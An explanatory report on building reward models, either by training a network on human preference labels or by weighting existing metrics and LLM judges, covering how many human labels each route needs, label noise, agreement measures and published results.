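# Training a reward model directly on human preferences or building one from existing metrics, and how much human data each needs

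## The two ways to build a reward model and how to count the human data in each

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which should be higher the better people would judge the response. Developers of AI systems use one where asking a person every time would be too slow or expensive. They can sample several responses and keep the one that scores highest, filter training data by score, or use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system step by step so that it produces more of whatever scores well. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes published work on each of these uses. People usually call the same function an evaluation metric when they use it to compare two versions of a system.

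Suppose a company uses a language model to condense customer complaints into two-sentence summaries. Its staff have made 100 judgements of the summaries, and the company wants an automatic scorer so that it can generate eight summaries of each complaint and show only the best. The company could use the 100 judgements to build a scorer in two ways.

One way to build a reward model is to train a neural network directly on human judgements, which produces a direct reward model. Suppose each judgement is a preference label, meaning that a person read two summaries of the same complaint and picked the better one. Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his book on reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes how developers usually use such labels. They take a language model, add a small layer that turns its internal representation of the text into one number, and train the combined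 model to give preferred responses higher numbers than rejected ones. Building a reward model "from scratch" means building it without existing metrics, though the network itself has almost always been trained already. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) started with a language model they had already trained to write summaries, and only the final scoring layer started from random values.

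The other way uses scorers that already exist, and uses the 100 labels only to decide how much each should count. For the complaint summaries, the scores might be a count of the words shared with a staff member's summary, a trained model's estimate of whether the complaint supports every statement in the summary, and a prompted large language model's (LLM's) rating from 1 to 5 of how clearly the summary states what the customer wants. Each score is a feature. In *MetaMetrics*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2024) give the general form, in which N metrics produce the scores y₁, …, y_N for an output and a function Φ combines them into one score, Φ(y₁, …, y_N). The human labels are used to choose Φ, the combiner, which may be as simple as a weighted sum. In a recent version, *JudgeProfile* (2026), an LLM judge rates responses on as many as 87 named attributes, and the labels determine only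 the weights given to those fixed ratings.

The result is a feature-based reward model. It counts as a full reward model, and Zhong and colleagues list MetaMetrics alongside other reward models in their survey. The two kinds can also overlap, because a feature can itself be a direct reward model. Winata and colleagues built one of their combinations entirely from reward models that other people had trained.

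### From word overlap to human comparisons

Metrics such as BLEU, for translation, and ROUGE, for summaries, came before reward models. Both count the words and word sequences that an output shares with a reference text written by a person. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes how researchers began using such metrics as rewards in the second half of the 2010s. A text generator learns by predicting the next word of a reference text, but its developers then grade its whole outputs with BLEU or ROUGE. To reduce this mismatch, researchers used the metric itself as the reward in reinforcement learning, first in translation and then in image captioning and summarisation.

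The scores went up, but the language often got worse, because a system can produce the right words without forming a fluent sentence. Researchers tried to fix this by mixing next-word training back in or by adding hand-designed reward functions. Adding those functions already produced a kind of feature-based reward, with weights that people guessed rather than fitted. Metrics that compare meaning as well as wording reduced the problem considerably. One of them, BLEURT, was released in 2020, evaluated in a public comparison of translation metrics, and used as an experimental reward the following year.

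Reward models learned from human comparisons developed separately. Christiano and colleagues introduced the method in 2017 for games and simulated robots. In summarisation, Böhm and colleagues learned a reward from human ratings of about 2,500 news summaries, and people preferred the system trained on it to one trained on ROUGE. Stiennon and colleagues then learned a reward from much more data, 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter system to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a system ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human-written summaries. People also preferred summaries produced by training against the learned reward to those produced by optimising ROUGE.

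After that, the learned reward model became the standard tool, though the evidence for it was narrow. It had beaten ROUGE alone, a single word-overlap count and about the weakest of the existing metrics. Gehrmann points out that the 2020 work left out the meaning-based metrics of its day. The work also doesn't show how a learned reward model compares with a fitted combination of several metrics.

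He argues more broadly that metrics and reward models do the same job in separate literatures. Each takes generated text and returns a score that should agree with people's judgement. A metric tends to cover one defined quality of one kind of output, while a reward model for a general assistant has to score responses to almost any request, including those the assistant ought to refuse. He does not think this difference in scope justifies separate terms and benchmarks.

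To measure how separate the fields are, he collected up to 300 papers a year, from 2021 to 2025, on each of evaluation metrics, reward models and LLM judges. He then searched the titles and abstracts of the works they cited for words such as "metric", "reward" or "judge". Fewer than 10% of the citations went from one field to another. Almost 40% of the reward-model papers' citations stayed within the field, compared with about 15 to 20% for the metric papers. The 2025 reward-model papers also cited newer work, which was 3.6 years old on average, compared with 5.0 years for the metric papers.

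The method is crude, and Gehrmann warns against relying on the exact figures. He left out "evaluation" as a search word because nearly every paper would match it. So a citation of the original ROUGE paper, which has "automatic evaluation of summaries" in its title, counts only if the abstract contains one of the chosen words. The true number of citations to metrics papers is probably somewhat higher than he found. But the pattern held from year to year and when he cut the sample to 100 or 200 papers. One visible effect is that a recent benchmark of reward models for translation had no translation metric among its baselines. In two small experiments he ran, dedicated metrics performed well against much larger language models. He does not want the fields to merge, because a score loses its value as a measure once a system has been trained against it.

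### Which labels to count

Human labels are expensive, so it matters how many a reward model needs. In *Preference Data*, another chapter of the same book, Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000 and reports that many new teams avoid the expense by using AI feedback or off-the-shelf reward models. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write that reward models typically need thousands of labels, and they offer a feature-based method that needs about 80. They measured the second figure but took the first from common opinion without testing it, and both figures are incomplete.

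They leave out the human data already inside the parts. In this report, task labels are those the company collects for its complaint summaries, and inherited labels are those used to train its metrics, judges or reward models. Ryan and colleagues' tool can draw on a bank of 48 existing metrics. Thirty-one of these, including BLEU, involve no supervised training. The other 17 do, and they include three reward models that were near the top of a public leaderboard. Supervised training does not always use human judgements of quality, so at most 17 of the metrics have inherited labels of this kind. Still, if the regression on 80 task labels gives one of those reward models a large weight, most of the human preference data behind the final score is inherited.

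SEAHORSE, a public dataset that Gehrmann uses in one of his experiments, contains more than 100,000 human judgements of summary quality in several languages. Its makers used it to train a metric that estimates whether a source text supports a summary. Suppose the company uses this metric as one of five features in its reward model for complaint summaries, fits the weights on 80 labels and keeps 20 back for checking. It could truthfully report that its reward model needed 80 labels, but the model would also rely on a dataset more than a thousand times that size, even if the metric used only part of it.

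LLM judges also inherit labels, and nobody outside the LLM's developer can count them. With fewer than 80 examples, Ryan and colleagues' tool by default skips the metric bank and uses only LLM judges that it writes for the task. Developers commonly tune such LLMs on preferences, and according to Lambert, the mix of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown. Reward models trained directly on preferences can inherit human data too. Stiennon and colleagues' summary scorer had learned from human-written summaries before its first comparison, and a team that starts from a chat model today inherits any preference data used to train it.

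Which count is right depends on the question. The company has to pay only for task labels, so 80 is the right count for its budget. But that doesn't mean a few dozen examples are enough to learn what people value in a summary. A comparison of how fast the two routes learn should give both the benefit of the same earlier human data, for instance by starting the direct route from a reward model that the feature route uses as a feature.

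Inherited labels are also more useful on some tasks than on others. Ryan and colleagues picked the best single metric in their bank for each of five tasks. For the helpfulness of chatbot replies, which some of the metrics were designed to judge, the best metric's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.33, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. For travel plans, which none of the metrics was designed to judge, it was 0.07. The travel figure is uncertain because the dataset has only 72 items, but one would expect a gap in this direction.

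It also matters whether a reported number covers only the labels used for fitting or includes those used for checking. On datasets with no official division, Winata and colleagues used 30% of the labels to fit the combination and 70% to test it. For the company, that would mean 30 labels for fitting and 70 for checking. Using 80 for fitting and 20 for checking would make the check much less precise. If the scorer agrees with people on 70% of pairs, a check on 20 independent pairs will typically show agreement between 50% and 90%, and a result at the bottom of that range is indistinguishable from a coin toss. With 70 pairs, the range narrows to about 59% to 81%. Ryan and colleagues could see that performance levelled off at around 80 labels because the three datasets they used held 360, 5,204 and 20,324 items, most of them available for testing or for settling the design. A team with 100 labels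 in total can use that finding but would have too few labels to establish it independently.

Lambert divides human judgements into rankings, in which a person orders responses to the same prompt, and ratings, in which a person scores each response separately. Reward models are usually trained on rankings. Some teams ask how strongly the person prefers one response, on a scale of up to eight points, but then keep only which one they preferred. Applications in daily use more often collect a thumbs up or down on a single response, or record what users do. For example, one dataset in *AutoMetrics* records whether programmers accepted a suggested piece of code.

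The same number of human judgments can provide different amounts of usable data, depending on their kind. If a staff member rates five summaries of the same complaint, the ratings yield up to ten ordered pairs, fewer if some ratings tie. These pairs are not independent, since one careless rating affects four of them. A hundred thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on summaries of a hundred different complaints yield no such pairs. A regression on features can use these ratings as they are, but the standard direct reward model cannot, because it learns from pairs. When several people judge each item, the total also depends on whether items or individual judgments are counted. An image-captioning dataset that Winata and colleagues use has 5,882 image-caption pairs with three annotators each, which makes 5,882 labels by the first count and 17,646 by the second.

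### Two measures of agreement

Pairwise accuracy is the share of unseen pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. Suppose the company has held back four pairs, and the reward model gives the preferred and rejected summaries 0.8 and 0.3 in the first pair, 0.6 and 0.5 in the second, 0.4 and 0.7 in the third, and 0.9 and 0.2 in the fourth. It ranks every pair correctly except the third, so its accuracy is 75%. Guessing would average 50%. The practical ceiling is well below 100% because people disagree. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, the hired labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

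Kendall's tau compares two whole rankings. Count the pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, subtract the pairs that they put in opposite orders, and divide by the number of pairs:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

where C and D are the two counts and n is the number of items. Suppose people rank four summaries A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the scorer gives them 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. Four items make six pairs. The scorer reverses B and C and has the other five right, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly opposite ones give −1.

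When there are no ties, tau is twice the accuracy over the same pairs, minus one. Ordering five of six pairs correctly is an accuracy of 83%, and 2 × 5/6 − 1 is again 0.67. By this rule, the 0.33 for chatbot replies would correspond to ordering about two pairs out of three correctly. The conversion is only rough for real data, because ratings from 1 to 5 produce many ties.

The two methods also differ in which pairs they count. Preference labels compare responses to the same prompt, but tau over a whole dataset can also compare summaries of different complaints. A scorer can raise its tau by giving higher scores to summaries of complaints that are easy to summarise. The company wants to pick the best of eight summaries of one complaint, so only the order within each complaint matters, and a good tau on the whole dataset does not guarantee that this order is right.

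## Training a reward model directly on preference labels

To collect preference labels, the company has its language model write two summaries of each complaint in a batch. A staff member sees the two summaries in random order and picks the one they prefer. Each label records a prompt x, the chosen response y_w and the rejected response y_l.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to choose between responses because they had found that people struggle to give consistent numerical scores. The researchers showed four responses at a time instead of two, so that labelers could compare more responses each time they read a prompt.

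The company next needs a network that turns text into a score. A language model's last layer scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. In the version of GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues used, this layer turns the 1,280 numbers that represent the text so far into 50,257 scores. They replaced it with a layer that multiplies each of the 1,280 numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers call the new layer a scalar head because it outputs a single number. Training adjusts its weights along with those in the rest of the network.

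The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into the probability of a choice:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as the chosen response pulls ahead. Training tries to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one pair, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *LRHP*, write the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as

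loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Suppose the network gives the chosen summary a score of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the network assigns a 69% probability to the staff member's choice. The loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the staff member had clicked on the wrong summary, the recorded choice would have a probability of only 31% and the loss would be 1.17. A network that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.69 on every pair.

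The size of each correction depends on the probability the network gave to the option not labeled as preferred. With the correct label, that probability is 0.31, so training slightly widens the gap between the scores. With the reversed label, it is 0.69, so the correction is more than twice as large and moves the scores in the wrong direction.

Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would fit the label exactly as well as 1.2 and 0.4. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the amount added to both scores, here 100, can differ from one prompt to the next. The company can therefore use the scores to pick the best of eight summaries of one complaint, but it can't safely send every summary scoring below 0.5 to a human for rewriting, because 0.5 may mean something different for each complaint.

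### What wrong labels cost

Researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' project agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons. Suppose each comparison has a true preference and each person independently departs from it with probability e. Two people then agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so 73% agreement implies that about 16% of each person's labels are wrong, which is lower than the 27% disagreement rate.

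Random errors of this kind shrink the gaps between scores without changing their order. If 16% of the labels on some type of pair are wrong, the loss is lowest when σ(score difference) is 0.84, a difference of about 1.7. With no errors, training would keep widening the gap indefinitely.

A reward model needs more labels when some of them are wrong. As a rough rule from learning theory, the number needed grows with 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong. Compared with perfect labelling, that is about twice as many labels at 16% errors, about six times as many at 30%, and a hundred times as many at 45%. Real labels can be worse than Stiennon and colleagues' were. Ziegler and colleagues used four-way choices, where guessing gives 25% agreement. They agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with their hired labellers only 38% of the time on the tone of a story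 and 46% on summaries.

More labels from the same people don't remove the errors those people share, and can reinforce them in the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues told their labellers to penalise inaccurate summaries but not copying. After 60,000 labels, the system they trained copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. The labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. They slightly preferred a trivial method, copying the first three sentences, to the trained system. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers used copying as a quick check on accuracy.

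Labeling conditions also matter. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of checking preference pairs, using the same annotators and three comparable sets of pairs. Each set was then used to improve a reward model that averaged 71.0 on public benchmarks. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, the average rose by 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from chance differences between the sets. It rose by 1.1 points when they also had notes on the type of task and the qualities to look for, and by 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and AI assistants. So the company might gain more by letting staff check the summaries against the customer's order history for its 100 labels than by asking for another 100 quick choices.

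### How accuracy grows with the number of labels

Early results on language suggested that the method needed little human data. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction either happily or with vivid description. With 5,000 labels, people preferred the trained system's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Increasing the number of labels to 20,000 made almost no difference. People preferred the 20,000-label system to the 5,000-label one only 52% of the time for happiness and 53% for description. Results were worse with fewer than 5,000 labels.

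They also trained a system using an existing sentiment classifier, trained on Amazon reviews, as the reward. People preferred the 5,000-label system to this one in 77% of cases. The classifier was a weak baseline because it was a single metric and had been trained on a different kind of text.

Summarization needed more labels, and the effect of adding them was less clear. Ziegler and colleagues compared systems trained with 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 labels. For Reddit posts, people preferred the 60,000-label system to the 15,000-label one 79% of the time, but preferred it to the 30,000-label one only 40% of the time. For news, the figures were 47% and 62%. Doubling the data probably didn't make the Reddit system worse. People were comparing systems trained with reinforcement learning, which gives noticeably different results from run to run, and this variation can hide a modest improvement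 in the reward model.

For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues got better results when they kept collecting labels on the model's outputs as it improved than when they collected all 60,000 labels on the original model's outputs, though they warn that part of the difference could be noise. A company that trains its summariser against a reward model may therefore have to pay for new labels as the summaries change.

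Stiennon and colleagues showed the effect of more data more clearly because they measured the reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs. Doubling the number of labels raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the network raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, going from 8,000 labels to 64,000 would add 3.3 points. Each additional point requires nearly doubling the number of labels, so the last few points before the model reaches the level of human agreement require by far the most labels.

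Two years later, *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs, so the dataset holds roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, less any ties. When the researchers shuffled these overlapping pairs and trained on them as if they were independent, the network overfitted in a single pass, memorising its training data and doing worse on new pairs. They avoided this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

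All of these projects used thousands of labels or more. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The company's 100 labels are well below that.

### What larger datasets have added

Recent work has produced both small, carefully labelled datasets and enormous, loosely labelled ones. Among the small ones, NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 contains about 10,000 pairs of responses that people rated, and HelpSteer3 contains about 40,000. Liu and colleagues trained the same kind of reward model separately on almost every popular public preference dataset and scored each model on seven benchmarks. The model trained on HelpSteer2 averaged 63.6, and the one trained on HelpSteer3 averaged 68.2. The difference is only a rough guide to the value of extra labels, since NVIDIA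 also changed the prompts and tasks.

The underlying network also matters a great deal. NVIDIA's own 70-billion-parameter reward model, from the HelpSteer2 line, averaged 71.6 on the same benchmarks and scored 93.9 on RewardBench, the oldest of them.

Liu and colleagues also pooled all the public datasets. The combined set gave an average of 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 of the best single dataset. Combining pairs from many sources brings in contradictory labels and uneven quality, which can cancel out the benefit of having more pairs.

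*WorldPM* (2025), by Binghai Wang and colleagues, tested scale more directly, using about 15 million preference pairs from public forums and networks of up to 72 billion parameters. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, accuracy kept improving with scale on questions with objectively correct answers, but not on matters of subjective preference. This suggests that even a very large general dataset may not reveal what one company's staff want from a summary, since that is partly a matter of taste.

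Skywork-Reward-V2 is the fullest recent attempt to make a small amount of human checking go a long way. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million public preference pairs, many with labels written by AI systems, and set out to find the good ones. They began with eight rounds of mixed human and AI labelling:

1. Annotators verified the labels on a set of pairs, using search engines and AI assistants where necessary.
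2. The researchers trained a reward model on pairs labelled by LLMs and tested it against the human-verified pairs.
3. For each human-verified pair, they retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked pool. A pair that the reward model got wrong brought in eight new ones. A pair that it got right brought in fewer the more confident it was. With a probability of 0.69, as in the worked example, it would bring in three.
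4. A group of LLMs labelled the new pairs, with similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples.

After these rounds, people labelled no more pairs. The researchers trained a second reward model on only the human-verified pairs. They used it, together with the LLMs and the best reward model so far, to decide which of the remaining tens of millions of pairs to keep, and ended up with 26 million.

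Most of the benefit came from this selection. In a test on an early version of the data, the average benchmark score rose only from 70.0 to 72.2 over eight rounds without selection, and from 71.0 to 79.0 with it. The score reached 83.0 when the researchers also reversed the labels on rejected pairs and put those pairs back in. Adding 12 million unselected pairs gave no improvement over the starting model. With about 290,000 selected pairs, an 8-billion-parameter reward model outperformed the best earlier public one, which had 70 billion parameters.

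Liu and colleagues report that fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification. The actual number may be much lower, since they also report that fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over roughly nine months, which comes to about 80,000 to 120,000. At the paper's estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, those labels would cost $8,000 to $84,000. Even this lower count is hundreds of times more labels than the company has, and it excludes the human labels already in the public datasets.

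### The comparison with a panel of LLM judges

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the trained reward model was worth using over the LLMs that had helped with the labelling. They combined those LLMs into a panel of judges, with no weights fitted to human labels, and ran it on the same seven benchmarks. The table gives the results for the main 8-billion-parameter model and for an experimental version also trained on the pairs with reversed labels.

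| Benchmark | Main model | With reversed pairs | Panel of LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 96.4 | 97.8 | 93.9 |
| RewardBench v2 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 83.2 |
| PPE Preference | 77.3 | 79.8 | 75.7 |
| PPE Correctness | 83.4 | 87.2 | 89.6 |
| RMB | 86.4 | 89.3 | 82.6 |
| RM-Bench | 92.8 | 96.0 | 89.0 |
| JudgeBench | 80.0 | 83.4 | 87.8 |
| Average | 85.8 | 88.6 | 86.0 |

The headline result, 88.6 for the trained model against 86.0 for the panel, comes from the experimental version. The main version is level with the panel on average. The results on individual benchmarks are more informative than the average. The panel did better on PPE Correctness and JudgeBench, which mostly test whether an answer is right. Both trained models did better on the other five, including PPE Preference, which is made up of real users' choices between chatbot replies.

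One would expect this if human labels mainly add information about taste, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The LLMs on the panel had written much of the reward model's training data, so the reward model reflects their judgement as well as the annotators'. The researchers also couldn't afford to sample the most expensive judges as often as the others. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and a panel of current models would probably be stronger, at least on the correctness benchmarks.

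The trained model is clearly cheaper to run than the panel. It processes each response once, with a network small enough for a single graphics card, while the panel needs repeated calls to several large models. On a private set of human judgements, the trained model's judgements matched people's 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o, one of the older judges.

### Training fewer weights, or reusing older labels

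Standard training adjusts billions of weights to fit the labels. One way to reduce the number of labels needed is to freeze the language model and train only a small network on its embedding, the list of numbers it uses to represent a text. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this with a network of fewer than 600,000 weights, trained on embeddings of 2,048 numbers from Gemma 2B, a language model with 2 billion weights. They compared it with reward models trained in the usual way from GPT-2 and Gemma 2B, using equal numbers of labels, from 500 to 10,000, and label error rates from about 5% to 45%.

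When labels were few or often wrong, the small network did at least as well as the Gemma reward model. It matched Gemma in every setting on prompts that tested harmlessness, but on helpfulness it fell behind as the labels became more numerous and accurate, because the larger model had more capacity to learn from them. The small network beat the GPT-2 reward model in every setting. It took 28 seconds to train on 10,000 samples using an ordinary processor, while Gemma 2B took well over an hour on a graphics card.

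Sun and colleagues don't say how many fewer labels the frozen approach needs to reach a given accuracy. Their labels also came from another reward model, with artificial errors added, so their results don't show how well the method works when human labellers share the same mistakes. Still, the results suggest that a team with a few hundred labels should try a small head before training a whole network. This version of the direct route is close to combining metrics, because an embedding is in effect 2,048 ready-made features without names.

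Another way to reduce the number of labels needed for a task is to train first on preference labels from other tasks. Wang and colleagues did this for helpfulness and harmlessness, treating labels for those two goals as scarce. They first trained a network on 849,000 pairs from nine datasets so that its internal representation of a pair captured the kind of preference involved. They used these representations to find 80,000 pairs from other datasets that resembled a sample of the target pairs. Then they trained a reward model on those 80,000 pairs, followed by the target labels.

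With the number of target labels held fixed, accuracy rose from 70.5% to 75.1% on helpfulness and from 71.8% to 75.8% on harmlessness. Most of the gain came from careful selection of the pairs. Training first on 80,000 randomly chosen pairs added less than one point, and with a different language model it slightly reduced accuracy on helpfulness. Training on 80,000 selected pairs gave better results than training on 100,000.

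Wang and colleagues report the gain in accuracy but not the number of labels saved. If Stiennon and colleagues' rate of 1.1 points per doubling applied here, matching the 4.6-point gain would take about sixteen times as many target labels. That is probably an overestimate, because accuracy tends to rise faster with each doubling when labels are few. The 849,000 pairs used for the selection method also included all 86,000 from the dataset that supplied the target labels, so the method relied on far more data about the target preference than the final training stage used, and a company with a new task would not have that extra data.

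*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) gives a figure for labels saved, but for simulated robot arms. Hejna and Sadigh trained a reward model on comparisons from 10 earlier tasks, using a form of meta-learning that looks for starting weights that can fit a new task well after a few steps of training. On six unseen tasks, they allowed a twentieth of the comparisons that an earlier method, PEBBLE, had used. For opening a drawer, that would be 1,250 comparisons instead of PEBBLE's 25,000.

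With this smaller number of labels, robots using the pretrained reward model eventually performed as well as robots trained on the true reward on every task but one. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few labels. A program that knew the correct reward supplied both the old and the new labels, so they were free and never wrong. The method also relies on the tasks having a lot in common. For example, Hejna and Sadigh suggest that comparisons from opening windows and drawers could help a robot learn what counts as opening a door. The company would need similarly few new labels only if it already had preference labels for something close to complaint summaries, such as summaries of support calls.

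### Replacing the human labels

LLMs can label preferences much more cheaply than people can. Liu and colleagues tested several labelling methods against the verified human labels in their own dataset. LLMs alone matched the verified labels on 75% of pairs with a fairly objective answer and 63% of subjective pairs. People without AI tools matched 81% and 76%. LLMs that were given similar human-verified pairs as examples did best, at 93% and 84%, but the examples came from the same verified set as the test labels, which may have inflated these scores.

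The gap also appeared in the trained reward models. Liu and colleagues repeated their eight rounds with the same pool of pairs but no human guidance in the selection. The average score levelled off at about 74, compared with 79 with human guidance. When they also reversed the labels on rejected pairs, the score was 74.5 without guidance and 83.0 with it. Dropping human guidance therefore removed the need for new human labels but lowered the score by between 5 and 9 points. Using a few human labels as examples recovered much of what purely automatic labelling lost, so this is one of the more promising uses for the company's 100 choices. However, Liu and colleagues had many thousands of examples and did not test how well the method works with 100.

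For problems with a correct answer, it may be possible to do without labels. A process reward model scores each step of reasoning, and training one usually requires people to mark where solutions go wrong, or at least a set of known answers. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs neither. It considers many solutions together and uses a language model's next-token probabilities to estimate where the first mistake in each is likely to be. The method located first mistakes up to 15 percentage points more accurately than an LLM judge, and it was about as good as process reward models trained with labels at choosing among finished solutions. A language model has no comparable way to work out which of two accurate summaries a customer service team would rather read.

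Ordinary web text can also supply comparisons. According to Li and colleagues, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a text reward model with the real continuation of a web page as the chosen response and continuations of other pages as the rejected ones. Li and colleagues adapted this method to images. They altered a single detail in web captions, such as the colour of a fence, then trained a linear head on a frozen vision-language model to score the original caption above the altered one. With the smallest model, the head had 2,048 weights. The only labelled data they used was a benchmark for choosing which layer of the network to read from, and that choice added 5.8 points.

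With a 32-billion-parameter model, the head scored 6.6 points above GPT-4o on one benchmark and about level with it on two others. The researchers also prompted the same model to act as a judge on just one benchmark, where it scored 4.7 points higher than the head. With 15,000 pairs each, training only the head worked better on altered captions than on a curated set of AI-labelled preferences. But training the whole network on the curated pairs raised accuracy by 11 points, so those pairs contained a good deal of information that a small head couldn't extract.

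What such a reward model learns depends entirely on how the rejected responses are made. For an idealised scoring function, Li and colleagues show that training leads towards

score(y) = (1/β) log(p(y | x)/q(y | x)) + C

where p is the probability of the response among real captions, q is its probability among the altered ones, and β and C are constants. The score is high for captions that look unlike the alterations. It has no term for how serious a mistake is, or for any quality that the alterations leave unchanged.

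In the experiments, the choice of rejected captions affected what the reward head learned. When the rejected captions came from other images, the head got 99% of its training pairs right but did worse on a benchmark than the model had before training, because it had learned to use length and style. When they came from an AI captioner, the head scored 36% on a benchmark, below chance. Two heads trained on separate halves of the altered captions had almost the same benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points in how well they detected invented details.

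The company could make similar pairs for free by changing a date or an amount in summaries its staff had already written. A reward model trained on these pairs should learn to detect factual errors. The company would still need its 100 labels to teach the model whether staff prefer a summary that opens with the customer's request or one that opens with the history of the problem.

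## Building a reward model from metric features

The company can also use its labels only to weight scores from existing tools, without fine-tuning any network. It chooses a set of features, computes each one for every labelled summary, and puts the scores on a common scale. Then it fits a combiner to the labels, drops the features that add little, and tests the result on labels it set aside.

### Choosing the features

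Word-overlap counts such as BLEU and ROUGE are the features that take the least computation. METEOR also matches word stems and synonyms, and chrF compares sequences of characters. None of these metrics measures whether a summary is true. For example, "the customer received a refund" and "the customer never received a refund" share almost every word. The company also won't have a staff-written summary of a new complaint to compare against, so it can't use this overlap to pick the best of eight summaries. It could instead count the words each summary shares with the complaint, or measure the summary's length.

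Overlap metrics such as METEOR and BLEU agree better with human ratings when there is a short correct answer to match against. On a pool of question-answering datasets, Winata and colleagues found that METEOR had a Kendall's tau of 0.49 with human ratings, compared with 0.33 for the best reward-model score they tried. On news summaries, METEOR's tau was only 0.10 and BLEU's was 0.13.

Trained metrics can detect paraphrases. BERTScore compares words by their embeddings, and BLEURT and COMET are also trained on human ratings. These metrics do best on the task they were made for. On translations from 2023, an average of several correlations with human ratings was 0.70 for BLEU, 0.78 for COMET and 0.83 for a group of newer metrics called XCOMET. On the news summaries, BLEURT's tau was 0.14, hardly better than BLEU's.

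A single metric often tracks one quality and misses another. SummaQA checks whether a question-answering model can answer questions about an article from the summary alone. On a second set of news summaries, its scores had a tau of 0.33 with people's ratings of faithfulness to the article and about zero with their ratings of coherence. BLEURT showed the opposite pattern, with 0.05 for faithfulness and 0.26 for coherence. Combining the two can capture both qualities, which is the main reason to expect a combination to do better than either metric alone.

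LLM judges can score almost any quality that a developer can describe. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) prompted ten judges to each rate one attribute, such as truthfulness, clarity, conciseness or harmlessness, from 0 to 4. They instructed the truthfulness judge to ignore tone and to give at most 0.9 if any central claim is false.

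Narrow questions also produce more reliable answers. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) report that LLMs are better at deciding whether a response contains an apology than at rating it against a long policy. They therefore asked yes-or-no questions and used the LLM's probability of answering "yes" as the feature. The judge still had to be a strong model. Accuracy, measured against the researchers' own answers, rose from 44% for the smallest LLM to 94% for the largest, which was about the size of GPT-4.

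Judges are also slower and more expensive to run. In Winata and colleagues' timings, BLEU scored 1,190 news summaries in under two seconds, while a GPT-4 judge called G-Eval took two hours. Running G-Eval on all 1,700 summaries in the dataset cost about $82, or 5 cents each. At that price, comparing eight summaries of a complaint on a single attribute would cost the company about 40 cents, though LLM prices have changed a lot since then.

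Some attributes can't be judged from the response alone. For example, a flattering review of a poem may be sincere or may only echo the user's opinion. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) handled this by removing the user's opinion from the prompt, generating new responses, and having the judge score how much the substance changed.

They also set out the most systematic procedure for writing features. They had an LLM turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 items for a judge to score, and revised the items over several rounds against four requirements:

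- The set should cover every behaviour that matters, including those nobody plans to adjust.
- Each item should describe a single behaviour.
- A higher score should always mean more of that behaviour.
- The judge should have enough information to score it, and should know what to do when the item doesn't apply.

The third requirement matters because a single weight can only reward more or less of a feature. Feedback can be too harsh or too soft, and a weight on one harshness scale can't penalize both, so Gaebler and colleagues score the two faults separately. The company would have the same problem with length if its staff disliked both very short and very long summaries.

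Developers can also find features automatically. In *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025), an LLM proposes yes-or-no descriptions of texts in a dataset, and a program keeps those that most help a second LLM predict the texts. In their tests, preference models built on these features did at least as well as models built on features experts wrote.

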